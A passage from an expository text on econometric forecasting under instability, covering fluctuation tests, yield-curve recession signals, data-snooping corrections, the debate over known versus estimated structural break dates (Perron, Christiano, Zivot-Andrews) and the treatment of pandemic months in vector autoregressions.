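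Drift also distorts full-sample tests. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu's *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* shows that if relative accuracy varies over time, the size of the standard test approaches zero in large samples. The test then almost never rejects when two forecasts are equally accurate on average, although it is meant to reject in 5 percent of such cases.

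With corrected standard errors, the result for the pound depends on how one measures accuracy. The random walk always forecasts zero change. If y is the actual change in the exchange rate and f is the interest-rate model's forecast, the loss difference is

y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f²

The term 2yf is positive whenever the model predicts the right direction. The term f² penalises large forecasts, including those that are large only because of errors in the estimated coefficients. A common adjustment adds f² back, leaving 2yf. The unadjusted version measures how well the model forecast in practice, and the adjusted version is meant to show whether interest rates would help a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. When Martins and Perron ran the corrected fluctuation test, the unadjusted version was barely significant in favour of the random walk, and the adjusted version was barely significant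 in favour of interest rates. None of their tests gave a significant result for the German mark.

Martins and Perron's own break tests on the adjusted loss differences for the pound found a highly significant change in September 1990. The average was 0.0002 before and −0.00004 after, which again suggests that interest rates helped in the 1980s. But a separate test on the months before the break gave a t-statistic of only 0.33, so they concluded that the model was never significantly better than the random walk.

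These two results are hard to reconcile. A t-statistic of 0.33 implies that the earlier average has a standard error of about 0.0006, more than twice the change that was highly significant in the break test. The evidence for a change must depend heavily on how the variance is estimated. Interest rates did better in the sample in the 1980s, but the evidence that this was more than luck is weak.

Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, point out that the fluctuation test's usual critical values can also be wrong when the volatility of the loss differences changes over time. Suppose two forecasts are always equally accurate, but their loss differences have a standard deviation of 2 in the first 60 months and 0.5 in the remaining 140. A standard error based on the whole sample is then too small for the first 60 months. As a result, the first window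 alone will have a t-statistic above 3.0 in about 8 percent of samples, although the whole search is supposed to have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

### Forecasts and signals of recession

Demetrescu and colleagues developed a version of the fluctuation test that can allow for changing volatility. They designed it mainly for forecasts whose underlying models are unknown, so that errors in the models' estimated coefficients do not distort the result. Its windows are very short relative to the evaluation sample, so it can also find brief episodes that longer windows would average away. They applied it to forecasts of output, housing starts, inflation and unemployment from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey beat simple statistical methods, such as a no-change forecast, mainly in recessions, and was about as accurate as those methods in calmer times.

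Recessions are short, so a forecast that is useful only in recessions may look no better than a simple method when judged on its average record. The best predictors may change as well. Rossi reports Ng and Wright's finding that the economic indicators that would have helped forecasters before the recession of 2007 to 2009 were different from those that helped in normal times.

The best-known signal of a US recession is the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on government debt of different maturities. Forecasters often summarise it as the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. This gap is normally positive, but it turns negative, or inverts, when investors expect short-term rates to fall, as those rates usually do in a recession. By a common count, the curve inverted ten times between 1966 and 2022, and in eight cases a recession began within about a year and a half. The exceptions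 were 1966, when growth slowed without a recession, and the inversion that began in late 2022, which lasted about two years while output grew by nearly 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024.

This failure may mean that the relationship has changed, but ten episodes are too few to tell. If every inversion had a 90 percent chance of leading to a recession, the chance of two or more false signals in ten would still be 26 percent. With a reliability of 80 percent, it would be 62 percent. One of the eight successes is also doubtful, because a pandemic caused the 2020 recession, and bond investors could hardly have foreseen it when the curve inverted in 2019.

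High inflation may explain why 2022 was different. The Federal Reserve had raised short-term rates quickly to bring inflation down, so investors could expect rates to fall again once it did, with or without a recession. If so, an inversion still shows that investors expect lower rates, but how well it predicts a recession depends on why they expect them. A forecaster would then do better to account for inflation than to discard the yield curve.

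### Share returns and pockets of predictability

Many researchers have claimed to find variables that predict the equity premium. Goyal and Welch compared these claims. They observed that the studies use different methods, variables and periods, and sometimes contradict one another, yet leave most readers with the impression that "prediction works". They found that most of the models later failed, which is the standard evidence against a stable relationship.

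Other researchers whom Rossi reviews found predictability only in parts of the record. Pesaran and Timmermann, for instance, found that oil prices were important for predicting share prices in the 1970s but not afterwards. Timmermann calls such episodes pockets of predictability, which fits his argument that when a forecasting method succeeds, investors' trading soon makes it stop working.

Rossi looked for pockets herself, using annual US data and six predictors, including the book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of companies relative to their market value), the default yield spread (the extra interest that riskier companies pay on their bonds) and the long-term interest rate. She estimated each model over a rolling twenty-year window. Forecasts based on the book-to-market ratio did well in the mid-1950s, and those based on the default yield spread predicted some of the rises of the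 mid-1970s, but both missed the large falls of the early 2000s.

The fluctuation test gives different answers for different benchmarks. In annual data, Rossi found no evidence that any of six predictors beat the historical average at any time. Against a random walk, all but the long-term interest rate were significantly better in some period, often the 1950s, but that is little use to an investor who could have used the historical average instead. In monthly data, however, Rossi, working with Odendahl and Sekhposyan, found some evidence of pockets of predictability relative to the historical average.

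### When a pocket is a fluke

Some pockets may exist only because researchers have searched for them. Rossi illustrates this with an example from the econometrician Halbert White. A swindler sends a free stock-market newsletter to many people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week, the swindler writes only to those who received the correct forecast, again dividing them in half, and repeats this each week. If the swindler starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will receive ten correct forecasts in a row, and may be willing to pay for the next one.

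A researcher who tries many predictors can also find a false pocket of predictability without intending to deceive anyone. The fluctuation test corrects for the search over periods but not for the search over predictors. If a researcher applies the test, at its intended size of 5 percent, to six unrelated and worthless predictors, the chance of at least one false pocket is 26 percent.

Researchers may also try several window lengths, benchmarks or starting dates and report the most striking result, and the usual critical values do not account for this. Rossi and Sekhposyan note that their own test is robust to a search across windows but not across window lengths. They still advise checking several lengths, which is consistent with this limitation if the researcher reports all the results.

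Rossi recommends White's correction for comparing many models. The researcher subtracts each model's average advantage from the actual loss differences, then draws from them repeatedly to create thousands of artificial samples. In each artificial sample, the best model leads only by luck. The best model in the real data counts as a discovery only if its advantage is larger than nearly all of the leads in the artificial samples. With 20 unrelated predictors and one period, the correction raises the critical t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.0.

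Correcting for the search across many models can change the conclusion. Rossi reports that Sullivan, Timmermann and White examined calendar effects, which are supposed patterns in share returns tied to particular days or months, and found no predictability after making this correction. But the correction works only if it includes every model that people have tried, and the number tried is usually unknown because failed attempts often go unpublished.

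A strict correction will also reject some real pockets, since a brief advantage seldom produces a very large t-statistic. Independent evidence can help. If higher interest rates attracted investors to the pound in the 1980s, similar currencies should show a similar pattern in the same years. The German mark shows no significant result, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively, because the tests have low power.

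Even a real pocket may be of little use to a forecaster. The fluctuation test usually assigns each result to the middle of its window, so with 60-month windows an analyst cannot compute the value for a given month until about 30 months later. If the pocket lasts five years, half of it may be over before the test can detect it.

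## Can a famous event supply the break date?

Searching many windows for a change requires a higher critical value, which reduces the test's power. Testing a single date seems to avoid this loss, and the stock-market crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 are obvious candidates. Econometricians have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether such a date can count as known in advance. Their dispute began over whether output returns to its old trend after a slump.

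### Perron's two dates

Let u be the percentage gap between output and its trend, and suppose that

uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If ρ is 0.8, a shock that lowers output by 10 percent leaves it 8 percent below trend a year later and about 1 percent below after ten years. If ρ is 1, output stays 10 percent lower permanently, and economists say the series has a unit root. After a slump, a forecaster who believes in a unit root will predict normal growth from the lower level, while one who believes ρ is 0.8 will predict faster growth than normal as output returns to trend.

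The standard test takes the unit root as its null hypothesis. Nelson and Plosser applied it in 1982 to 14 long US series, including output, prices and wages. They could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate, according to Byrne and Perman's survey, *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (2006). Many researchers concluded that most shocks to the economy have permanent effects.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, objected that a single break could produce the same result. Suppose output fluctuates closely around a trend whose level drops by 20 percent in 1930. If an analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, output will stay on the same side of the line for many years at a time. Its deviations from the line will hardly seem to fade, so the estimate of ρ will be close to 1. Perron showed that the standard test then cannot reject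 a unit root, however long the series.

His own test includes the break in the regression. Leaving out some terms for past changes in output, one version is

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here y is the logarithm of output, t is time, and D is 0 before the break date and 1 from then on. Perron modeled the 1929 crash as a drop in the level of Nelson and Plosser's series. He let the trend in quarterly US gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) after the Second World War change slope in 1973. He rejected a unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series and for postwar GNP. In his view, the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects on most of these series.

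Perron noted that this conclusion holds only if we treat the crash and the slowdown after 1973 as exogenous, meaning that they came from outside the process that generates the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

### Fixed dates and searched dates

Perron's critical values assume a break date that the analyst knew beforehand. So does the best-known test for a break in a regression, which Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. Hansen (1992) describes several equivalent ways to compute it. In one of them, the analyst estimates the coefficient separately before and after the date and compares the difference with its standard error (SE):

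W = (β₂ − β₁)² / (SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the estimate is 0.6 before the date and 0.1 after it, each with a standard error of 0.15, then W is 0.25/0.045, or 5.6. The 5 percent critical value for one coefficient is 3.84, the square of 1.96, so the Chow test rejects the null hypothesis of no break.

In the same year, Richard Quandt suggested computing the statistic at every possible date and using the largest. Hansen explains that researchers seldom did this because nobody knew how large a value chance alone would produce. Donald Andrews and others worked this out around 1990, and econometricians now call the procedure the sup-Wald test. It usually excludes break dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, because they would leave too few observations for one of the two estimates. With this trimming, the 5 percent critical value for a break in one coefficient is about 8.7 in Andrews's corrected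 table.

The statistic of 5.6 is therefore significant if the analyst fixed the date in advance, with a p-value of about 2 percent, but the p-value is about 20 percent if 5.6 is the largest value from a search. In a long series without a break, the largest statistic exceeds 3.84 roughly 40 percent of the time.

An analyst who picks the break date from a plot and then runs a Chow test has already searched the data by eye. Hansen argues that using a historical event avoids this problem only if the analyst can show that the choice of event did not depend on the data. He thinks the oil shock, which he dates to 1974, clearly fails this condition, because economists associate it with a slowdown only after seeing output slow down.

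### Christiano's recalculation

In *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988, published in a journal in 1992), Christiano measured how much the choice of break date matters. He was responding to Perron's 1987 working paper, *The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Using quarterly US GNP from 1948 to 1987, he computed an F statistic, which is related to W, for a change in the level and slope of the trend at each of 154 dates.

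To find out what statistics would arise by chance, he fitted a model without a break and drew its errors in random order to create 1,000 artificial histories of GNP. He computed all 154 statistics in each history. He did this for two models, one in which output returns to a straight trend and one with a unit root. The table gives the value an F statistic must exceed to be significant at the 5 percent level.

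| How the analyst chose the date | Output returns to trend | Unit root |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, ordinary F table | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Fixed in advance (early 1968), simulated | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Largest F from 1973 to 1978 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Largest F in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Largest F at any date | 10.2 | 12.7 |

The ordinary table of critical values is wrong even for a break date fixed in advance. Output is so persistent that it can stay far from a straight trend for years without any break, and the table does not allow for this in a sample of 40 years. If output returns to trend, persistence raises the critical value from 3.1 to 5.5, and searching for the date raises it further to 10.2.

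The largest F statistic in the actual data was 6.14, for the first quarter of 1950. Its p-value is 0.3 percent by the ordinary table. When Christiano accounted for the search over dates, the p-value rose to over 40 percent in one model and about 70 percent in the other. An analyst who picks the date with the largest statistic and then uses the ordinary table will find a break in at least 98 percent of histories that contain none.

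The F statistic for a break in the second quarter of 1973 was 3.17, which is just significant by the ordinary table. But the simulated p-values, which treat the date as fixed in advance, are 16 and 35 percent. In this test, then, a break in 1973 is not significant even without adjusting for the use of hindsight in choosing the date.

Hindsight matters more for Perron's own test. Christiano found the test's fixed-date critical values to be nearly correct, and the result for postwar GNP was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. The p-value would rise to between 15 and 20 percent if Perron had in effect chosen the best date between 1973 and 1978, and to 23 percent if he had chosen from the whole decade. Christiano did not recalculate the results for the longer series, but he thought they might well survive.

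### How many rejections survived

Byrne and Perman explain that Zivot and Andrews (1992) ran Perron's regression with the break at each possible date, took the date most unfavourable to a unit root, and used critical values that allow for this choice. Their test left out unemployment, for which Nelson and Plosser had already rejected a unit root. Perron had rejected a unit root for 10 of the remaining 13 series. Zivot and Andrews rejected it for only three of those 10: real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production.

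The number of rejections depends on the method. Zivot and Andrews rejected a unit root for three series using critical values they simulated for series of this length, and for six using critical values for very long series. Lumsdaine and Papell later allowed two breaks at unknown dates and rejected it for five. Some of Perron's rejections therefore held, including the one for long-run real GNP, but most depended on treating 1929 as known.

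Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, tested for a unit root in the postwar output of seven countries. They also estimated the break date from the data. They could reject a unit root in favour of a trend whose slope had changed only for Japan, with a p-value of 3 percent. The p-value for the United States was about 50 percent. They mention that Zivot and Andrews did not find a significant result for postwar US GNP either.

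Tests of this kind often have low power, so a non-rejection does not prove that US output has a unit root. It also does not rule out a change in the 1970s. When Banerjee and colleagues assumed a unit root and looked for a change in average growth, they found a significant slowdown in France, Germany and Italy, but not in the United States. The estimated date for France and Italy was the second quarter of 1974, soon after the oil shock. For Germany, it was late 1960, although the evidence for a slowdown was also significant just before 1974.

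A famous event may not mark the break, even if growth was much lower after it. In Japan, the estimated break came at the end of 1969, almost four years before the 1973 oil shock. Growth averaged 9.2 percent a year before the break and 4.4 percent after it. An analyst who split the series in 1973 would also have found a large fall in growth.

Boldea and Hall (2025) point out in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result from any fixed-date test may reflect a change at another date. Suppose average growth falls from 4 to 2 percent after year 40 of a 100-year series, and an analyst tests for a break after year 50. Growth averages 3.6 percent in the first half and 2 percent in the second, so the analyst will find a fall of 1.6 percentage points, four fifths of the true fall, and may attribute it to the wrong event.

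Estimating the date can also mislead. French output dropped sharply during the general strike of 1968, and Banerjee and colleagues smoothed over that quarter. When they used the original figures, one of their tests showed a significant break in 1968, which they dismissed as the effect of people going back to work. Kilian and Ohanian have argued that the Depression and the Second World War can make such tests misleading in a similar way.

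### The argument from hindsight

The objection to Perron's dates is that economists remember an event as a turning point because the series moved after it, so the date they choose depends on the data. The critical values of a fixed-date test are valid only if the date is chosen independently of the data, so the test would reject a true null hypothesis too often.

The claim about critical values can be proved mathematically, and Christiano's simulations confirm it. The claim about memory is partly true. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by a larger percentage than on any day in 1929, but no depression followed, and hardly anyone proposes 1987 as a break in output. If output had recovered quickly in 1930, the crash of 1929 would probably be no more popular as a break date than that of 1987. The oil shock is a less clear case, because historians would remember the 1973 embargo whatever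 happened to growth. But Banerjee and colleagues argue that economists find it a plausible date for a break in growth because they already know that growth slowed afterwards.

Christiano mentions the tax cut of 1964 and the financial deregulation of the 1980s as other events that could have changed the trend. A researcher who would have picked one of these if growth had changed then has chosen 1973 by searching, even without testing any other date.

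This objection applies less to some events. Byrne and Perman cite a study of German monetary policy that placed a break at reunification. Reunification added East Germany's population to the country's statistics, so a researcher would have had reason to allow for a break there without looking at the series.

It is harder to establish how strongly Perron's dates depended on the data. In postwar GNP, the F statistic is largest in 1950 and Perron's own test gives its strongest result in 1965, so he did not simply choose 1973 because it suited him best. Critical values that allow for a search through the whole sample are therefore probably too strict for his choice, and Christiano concedes that they may reduce power too much. But even if the analyst only searches between 1973 and 1978, picking the best date and using the correct critical values for a fixed date raises the size of a test from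 the intended 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

The right correction lies somewhere between the one for no search and the one for a full search, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which date the researcher would have chosen under other circumstances. Christiano points out that even a researcher who considered only a few dates may have taken them from a colleague who had examined the whole series.

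Perron's condition that the events be exogenous does not remove this difficulty, because an event can have causes outside the economy, as an embargo may, while the analyst's choice of it depends on the data. Suppose a researcher lists ten wars, embargoes and natural disasters, all exogenous to the economy, and tests only the one that preceded the largest slowdown. The ordinary critical value is too low for this test because the researcher used the data to choose the event.

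Whether the events were exogenous to the economy does matter for forecasting. Perron's regression treats the two breaks as fixed features of the trend, so its forecasts do not allow for a third. Banerjee and colleagues find this unsatisfying because changes in productivity growth and economic policy are unpredictable. They prefer to think of breaks as rare, very large and persistent shocks. On that view, a forecaster should allow for another break and give a wider margin of uncertainty.

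Perron has a better reply to Zivot and Andrews. In *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) point out that Perron's original test allowed for a break whether or not the series had a unit root. The null hypothesis of Zivot and Andrews is a unit root *without* a break, so if their test rejects, the series may still have a unit root and a break. Zivot and Andrews therefore changed both the null hypothesis and the treatment of the date, and the fall from ten rejections to three does not measure the effect of hindsight alone.

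But Perron's test also needs the right date. Kim, Leybourne and Newbold's *Spurious rejections by Perron tests* shows that when a series has a unit root and a break, the test can falsely reject the unit root if the analyst misdates the break. This can happen for more break dates than with a test that ignores the break. An analyst who relies on a famous date therefore has to defend its accuracy as well as its independence from the data.

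### A historical split without a significant break

Researchers who split a forecasting equation at historical dates face the same problem. DeLong and Summers argued that fluctuations in US output were more persistent during the Depression and the war than before or after. Hansen took annual growth in output per person from 1889 to 1987, split it at the dates they recommended and regressed each year's growth on the previous year's.

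| Period | Coefficient on last year's growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1929 | −0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1930–1947 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 1948–1987 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The coefficient rises by 0.72 between the first two periods, almost four times the standard error of the difference. Someone who trusted these figures would use quite different forecasting equations for a depression and for normal times. Hansen then used a test that requires no break date to check whether the coefficient was constant over the whole period. The statistic was 0.19, far below the 5 percent critical value of 0.47.

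Neither result is conclusive. The middle period has only 18 observations, so its standard error is unreliable, and Banerjee and colleagues consider the dates dependent on the data because historical evidence suggested them. Hansen's test has little power in a sample of this length. When he simulated histories in which the coefficient varied, the test detected the variation at most 30 percent of the time, even at the 10 percent level. The evidence for a change in the error variance was stronger, though significant only at the 10 percent level.

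### Forecasting from an estimated date

A forecaster who accepts that a break occurred still needs to estimate the current coefficients, and the estimates depend on the date chosen for the start of the new period. Choosing too early a date includes old data that bias the estimates, while choosing too late a date discards useful data.

Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, illustrate this with US productivity growth, which many economists believed had risen in the mid-1990s. They used 136 quarterly observations to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals for average growth after the break.

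| Method | Interval (% a year) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Break assumed in late 1995, as other economists had suggested | 1.36 to 3.42 | 2.06 |
| Break estimated from the data, early 1997 | 1.97 to 3.27 | 1.30 |
| Elliott and Müller's method for an unknown date | 1.99 to 3.37 | 1.38 |

Moving the break date by five quarters raises the lower end of the interval from 1.36 to 1.97 percent. Over ten years, that raises a pessimistic forecast of tax revenue by about 6 percent. A test did not reject constant average growth even at the 10 percent level, so the break itself was uncertain.

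The narrow interval in the second row treats the estimated break date as the true one. Elliott and Müller show that a test of the current average that does this can reject a true null hypothesis almost 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. The problem disappears only when the break is so large that its date can be estimated precisely. In the productivity series, even a shift of 2.8 percentage points would leave the false rejection rate above 10 percent for some break dates, and the apparent rise was only 1.1 points. Testing for a break first, and using the whole sample if the test does not reject, raises the worst-case false rejection rate further.

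A simple remedy would be to raise the critical value of the t-test from 1.96 to about 4.9, but the test would then have very little power. Elliott and Müller's own method uses the estimated break date when there is strong evidence of a large break and otherwise takes account of many possible dates. In this example, its interval is only slightly wider than the one based on the estimated date. An analyst who knew that growth rose in late 1995 could use the narrower interval, but Elliott and Müller see no reason to trust its stated 95 percent confidence level without such knowledge.

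### Searches that find too many breaks

The sup-Wald test allows for a search across dates, but its usual critical values rest on other assumptions that economic data often violate. Boldea and Hall point out that they are invalid if the variance of the data changes while the coefficients stay the same, as may have happened in the Great Moderation. They recommend a bootstrap, which uses the series itself to find out how large the statistic would be without a break:

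1. Estimate the model on the full sample, without a break.
2. Multiply each error by a random number, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability. A period of large errors then remains a period of large errors.
3. Add these errors to the model's fitted values to create an artificial series, and compute the largest break statistic.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and compare the actual statistic with the artificial ones.

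Too many coefficients can also distort the test. Gupta and Seo (2025), in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models*, simulated regressions without a break and applied the sup-Wald test at an intended size of 5 percent. They repeated this with errors of different distributions and degrees of volatility clustering, so the table gives ranges.

| Observations | Coefficients tested | Size of sup-Wald test | Size of Gupta and Seo's test |
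|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 17–19% | 10–13% |
| 250 | 9 | 42–43% | 11–13% |
| 500 | 9 | 16–18% | 5% |
| 500 | 13 | 30–32% | 3–4% |

With 250 observations and 15 percent trimming, the shortest subsample contains about 37 observations, which is very few for estimating nine coefficients. Gupta and Seo's own test corrects for the number of coefficients and for complicated forms of dependence over time. It is still unreliable with 250 observations, though much less so than the standard test.

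The error does not always go in the same direction. When Gupta and Seo simulated series of 500 observations, each forecast from 18 of its own past values, the sup-Wald test rejected in less than 2 percent of samples. They also doubt that the kind of bootstrap Boldea and Hall recommend can give correct critical values when a model has many coefficients, and they use it only to correct the average level of their statistic.

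The two tests often disagree on US data from 1949 to 2019. For a model that predicts quarterly GDP growth from its last six values, the p-value is 4 percent with the sup-Wald test and 22 percent with Gupta and Seo's test. For a model that predicts monthly industrial production from its last 18 values, the p-values are 0.5 and 53 percent. An analyst using the standard sup-Wald test would conclude that both models had a structural break, but Gupta and Seo's corrected test provides little evidence of one in either model.

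The evidence of breaks in the relationship between oil prices and output is more robust. In a model where GDP growth depends on six past values of both growth and oil prices, the sup-Wald test and its corrected version both reject stability at the 5 percent level for all three measures of oil prices that Gupta and Seo tried. But the tests disagree for industrial production after 1980 when the model uses 18 past values and an oil price measure that counts only rises above the previous year's peak. The sup-Wald p-value is then close to zero, while the corrected p-value is 55 percent.

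Researchers who suspect several breaks usually test for one more at a time and stop when a test no longer rejects. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes a software package for break tests, recommends first testing for any breaks at all, up to a maximum such as three. According to the paper, the whole procedure then has at most the size of the individual tests. Boldea and Hall suggest a stricter 1 percent level for each test when looking for up to five breaks, so that the overall size stays below 5 percent. This gives some protection in short samples, but the tests will miss more real breaks. Neither rule helps if the individual tests reject far too often, as the sup-Wald test does in Gupta and Seo's larger regressions.

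## Are wars, depressions and pandemics breaks or temporary shocks?

A break test can also mislead when the effects of a disaster take years to fade. Output lost in a depression may eventually come back, but until then the series looks much as it would after a permanent fall.

Before cutting a series, a forecaster needs to know whether a war, depression or pandemic was a lasting break or a temporary shock. Earlier data describe a different process if the break was lasting, but they are still informative if the shock was temporary, because only the extreme years distort estimates. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in normal years, and a five-year war ends in year 50 of a 60-year series. If average growth is the same before and after the war, an analyst who uses only the ten postwar years will estimate it with a standard error of 0.63 points. Leaving out only the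 five war years lowers the standard error to 0.27 points.

### The Depression and the war in US output

In the official figures, US output fell by 26 percent from 1929 to 1933. It was then 35 percent below a path that starts in 1929 and grows by 3.3 percent a year, the average since 1930. Output was 30 percent above this path by 1944 but only 4 percent above it by 1950, so the effects of the Depression and the war seem to have mostly disappeared within about twenty years. This conclusion depends on the growth rate chosen for the path. At 3 percent a year, output in 1950 was 11 percent above the path, which could suggest a permanent gain. At 4 percent, it was about 10 percent below, which could suggest a permanent loss.

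Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, argued that under standard economic theory, wars and depressions have large but temporary effects. They simulated output from a simple model with such effects and ran the Zivot-Andrews test, which searches for the date of a break in the trend. In samples of moderate length, the test indicated a break with high probability, even though the effects of the simulated wars and depressions were temporary.

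The length of the sample matters because a slump affects averages long after most of it has faded. Suppose output drops 30 percent below its trend and then closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year. An analyst who knows the trend but assumes the drop was permanent will estimate its size as the average gap since the event. That estimate is 13 percent with 10 years of data after the drop, 5 percent with 30 years and 1.5 percent with 100. The regression in the Zivot-Andrews test includes last year's output, which allows shocks to fade, but only at a single estimated rate. A break can still improve the fit if a depression fades at a different rate from ordinary recessions.

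Critical values that allow for a search over break dates do not solve this problem. In the journal version, *Unit Roots, Trend Breaks, and Transitory Dynamics* (2002), Kilian and Ohanian point out that rejecting a unit root supports a broken trend only if no third model is plausible.

They advise using these tests only when an apparent break has no plausible economic explanation. This condition is hard to meet, because most apparent breaks in a long output series occur near a war, a slump or a change of policy. Their simulations assume that the Depression was temporary, so they cannot establish that it was, but they do show that a significant Zivot-Andrews statistic is weak evidence against this view.

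Long records offer some support for treating these events as temporary shocks. Diebold and Senhadji (1996) used US output data going back to about 1870 and rejected a unit root in favour of a trend without any break. However, interpolation in the nineteenth-century figures can make output seem more closely tied to a trend than it was.

### What a war can change for good

Even if output returns to its old path, the economy may work differently afterwards. The US government created federal deposit insurance in 1933 to stop bank runs and began withholding income tax from wages in 1943, and it kept both after the Depression and the war. The number of Americans who paid income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945.

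A broad income tax introduced during a war can change how shocks spread through the economy. Suppose households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of after-tax income. Without an income tax, a 1-dollar fall in investment eventually lowers output by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.50 dollars, because each loss of income reduces spending further. With a 25 percent tax, households lose only 75 cents of after-tax income for every dollar of lost output, so output falls by 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82 dollars. An equation estimated on prewar data would overstate the effect of a fall in investment by more than a third, even if average growth were the same as before the war.

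The war would then be a temporary shock to output but a structural break in the coefficient on investment. A forecaster who uses only average growth could keep the prewar data, but one who uses investment as a predictor would have reason to doubt them.

International evidence suggests that large events often change the level of output too. In *The Unit Root Hypothesis in Long-Term Output*, Bendavid, Lumsdaine and Papell allowed for two breaks in the output of 16 countries and found evidence of both in three quarters of the data. Most were changes in level. They also found that the size of these changes was related to changes in growth, as the standard growth model predicts. In that model, a country that has lost factories and machines grows faster than usual while it replaces them. A sudden fall followed by unusually fast growth may therefore be a single shock and the slow recovery from it,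 and Kilian and Ohanian's objection would also apply to these breaks.

### Four ways to treat an extreme year

An analyst who decides that an event was temporary still has to deal with the extreme observations. Suppose growth averages 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, over 39 ordinary years and is −10 percent in one other year.

If the analyst keeps the extreme year, the estimated mean is (39 × 2 − 10)/40, or 1.7 percent, which is 0.3 points too low. Dropping the year or adding a dummy variable for it gives 2 percent. The dummy equals 1 in the extreme year and 0 in all others, so its coefficient absorbs the whole difference of −12 points.

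The analyst can also assume that the error in the extreme year came from a distribution with a larger variance. The best estimate weights each year by the inverse of its error variance. If the standard deviation was ten times larger in the extreme year, the variance was 100 times larger, so that year gets a weight of 0.01. The estimated mean is (78 − 0.1)/39.01, or 1.997 percent.

| Treatment of the extreme year | Estimated mean growth (%) | Standard deviation of next year's growth |
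|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.70 | 2.7 |
| Drop it | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Dummy variable | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Larger error variance | 1.997 | Between 2 and 20, depending on how fast the variance returns to normal |

The last three treatments give almost the same mean but can imply very different margins of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 2, growth of −10 percent is six standard deviations below the mean. If errors are normally distributed, that should happen about once in a billion years, yet it has just happened once in 40 years. Keeping that year in the sample raises the standard deviation to 2.7, but such a collapse should still happen only about once in 100,000 years.

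A year dropped from the estimation sample still affects the forecast if the model uses past values. Suppose a model forecasts growth as 1 percent plus half of last year's growth, and last year's growth was −10 percent. The forecast is then −4 percent, whether or not the analyst used that year to estimate the coefficients. An analyst who treats the figure as missing would replace it with the value the model expected. If that was 2 percent, the forecast is also 2 percent. Whether to use the actual figure or replace it depends on whether the collapse will persist as ordinary slumps do.

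Forecasters can also discount extreme months partially instead of keeping or dropping them. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* gives each extreme month a dummy variable and uses a prior, an assumption about likely values that the data can revise, to limit how much of that month's movement the dummy absorbs. If the dummies absorb everything, the effect is the same as dropping the months. In his application, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic period.

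Analysts who drop extreme values also need a rule for identifying them. A common one is to discard values more than ten times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from the median of a series. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports that when researchers used this kind of rule to build an index of US economic activity, it removed 40 observations in a single month of 2020, but the index still showed an enormous fall. That is reasonable for an index of activity, but the rule would not have kept the pandemic out of a forecaster's estimates.

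### Giving 2020 a larger variance

The pandemic forced many forecasters to choose among these treatments. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, used a larger error variance. Their model was a vector autoregression (VAR) of monthly US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices up to May 2020. They assumed that the errors in every equation were s times their usual size, with s equal to 1 before March 2020. They estimated a separate s for March, April and May and let it decline afterwards:

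s, k months after May = 1 + (s in May − 1) × ρᵏ

The estimates were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore had 1/70², or about 0.0002, of the weight of an ordinary month.

The start date of the larger variance is easier to defend than the break dates in the previous section, since everyone knew when the lockdowns started. Lenza and Primiceri also estimated s from the data. If March 2020 had been an ordinary month, the estimate would probably have been close to 1, whereas an analyst who drops a month never finds out whether it was unusual.

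When they treated the three pandemic months like any others in more than thirty years of data, the estimated responses to a rise in unemployment grew without limit and the forecasts became unreasonable. Dropping these months gave nearly the same estimated responses as giving them a larger variance, so they consider dropping the months acceptable for estimating coefficients.

Lenza and Primiceri object to dropping the pandemic months when the purpose is to forecast. They used their model to forecast consumption and employment, assuming that unemployment would fall to 9 percent by the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later, as professional forecasters expected. Without the pandemic months, the forecasts had very narrow margins. When the months were included with a larger variance, the margins were much wider and consumption recovered faster. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the data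 "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the version published in 2022, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

The more cautious wording is appropriate because the data up to May 2020 contained no information about how quickly s would decline. Lenza and Primiceri used a prior centred on a ρ of 0.8, which implies errors still five times their usual size in December 2020 and more than twice their usual size in May 2021. They acknowledge that the width of the margins after May depended on this prior.

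However, they left out data from before December 1988 because earlier research had found that inflation has reacted less to economic activity since the 1990s. They considered this change lasting, whereas the shock they kept in the sample was, in their view, temporary.

### Leaving the pandemic out in real time

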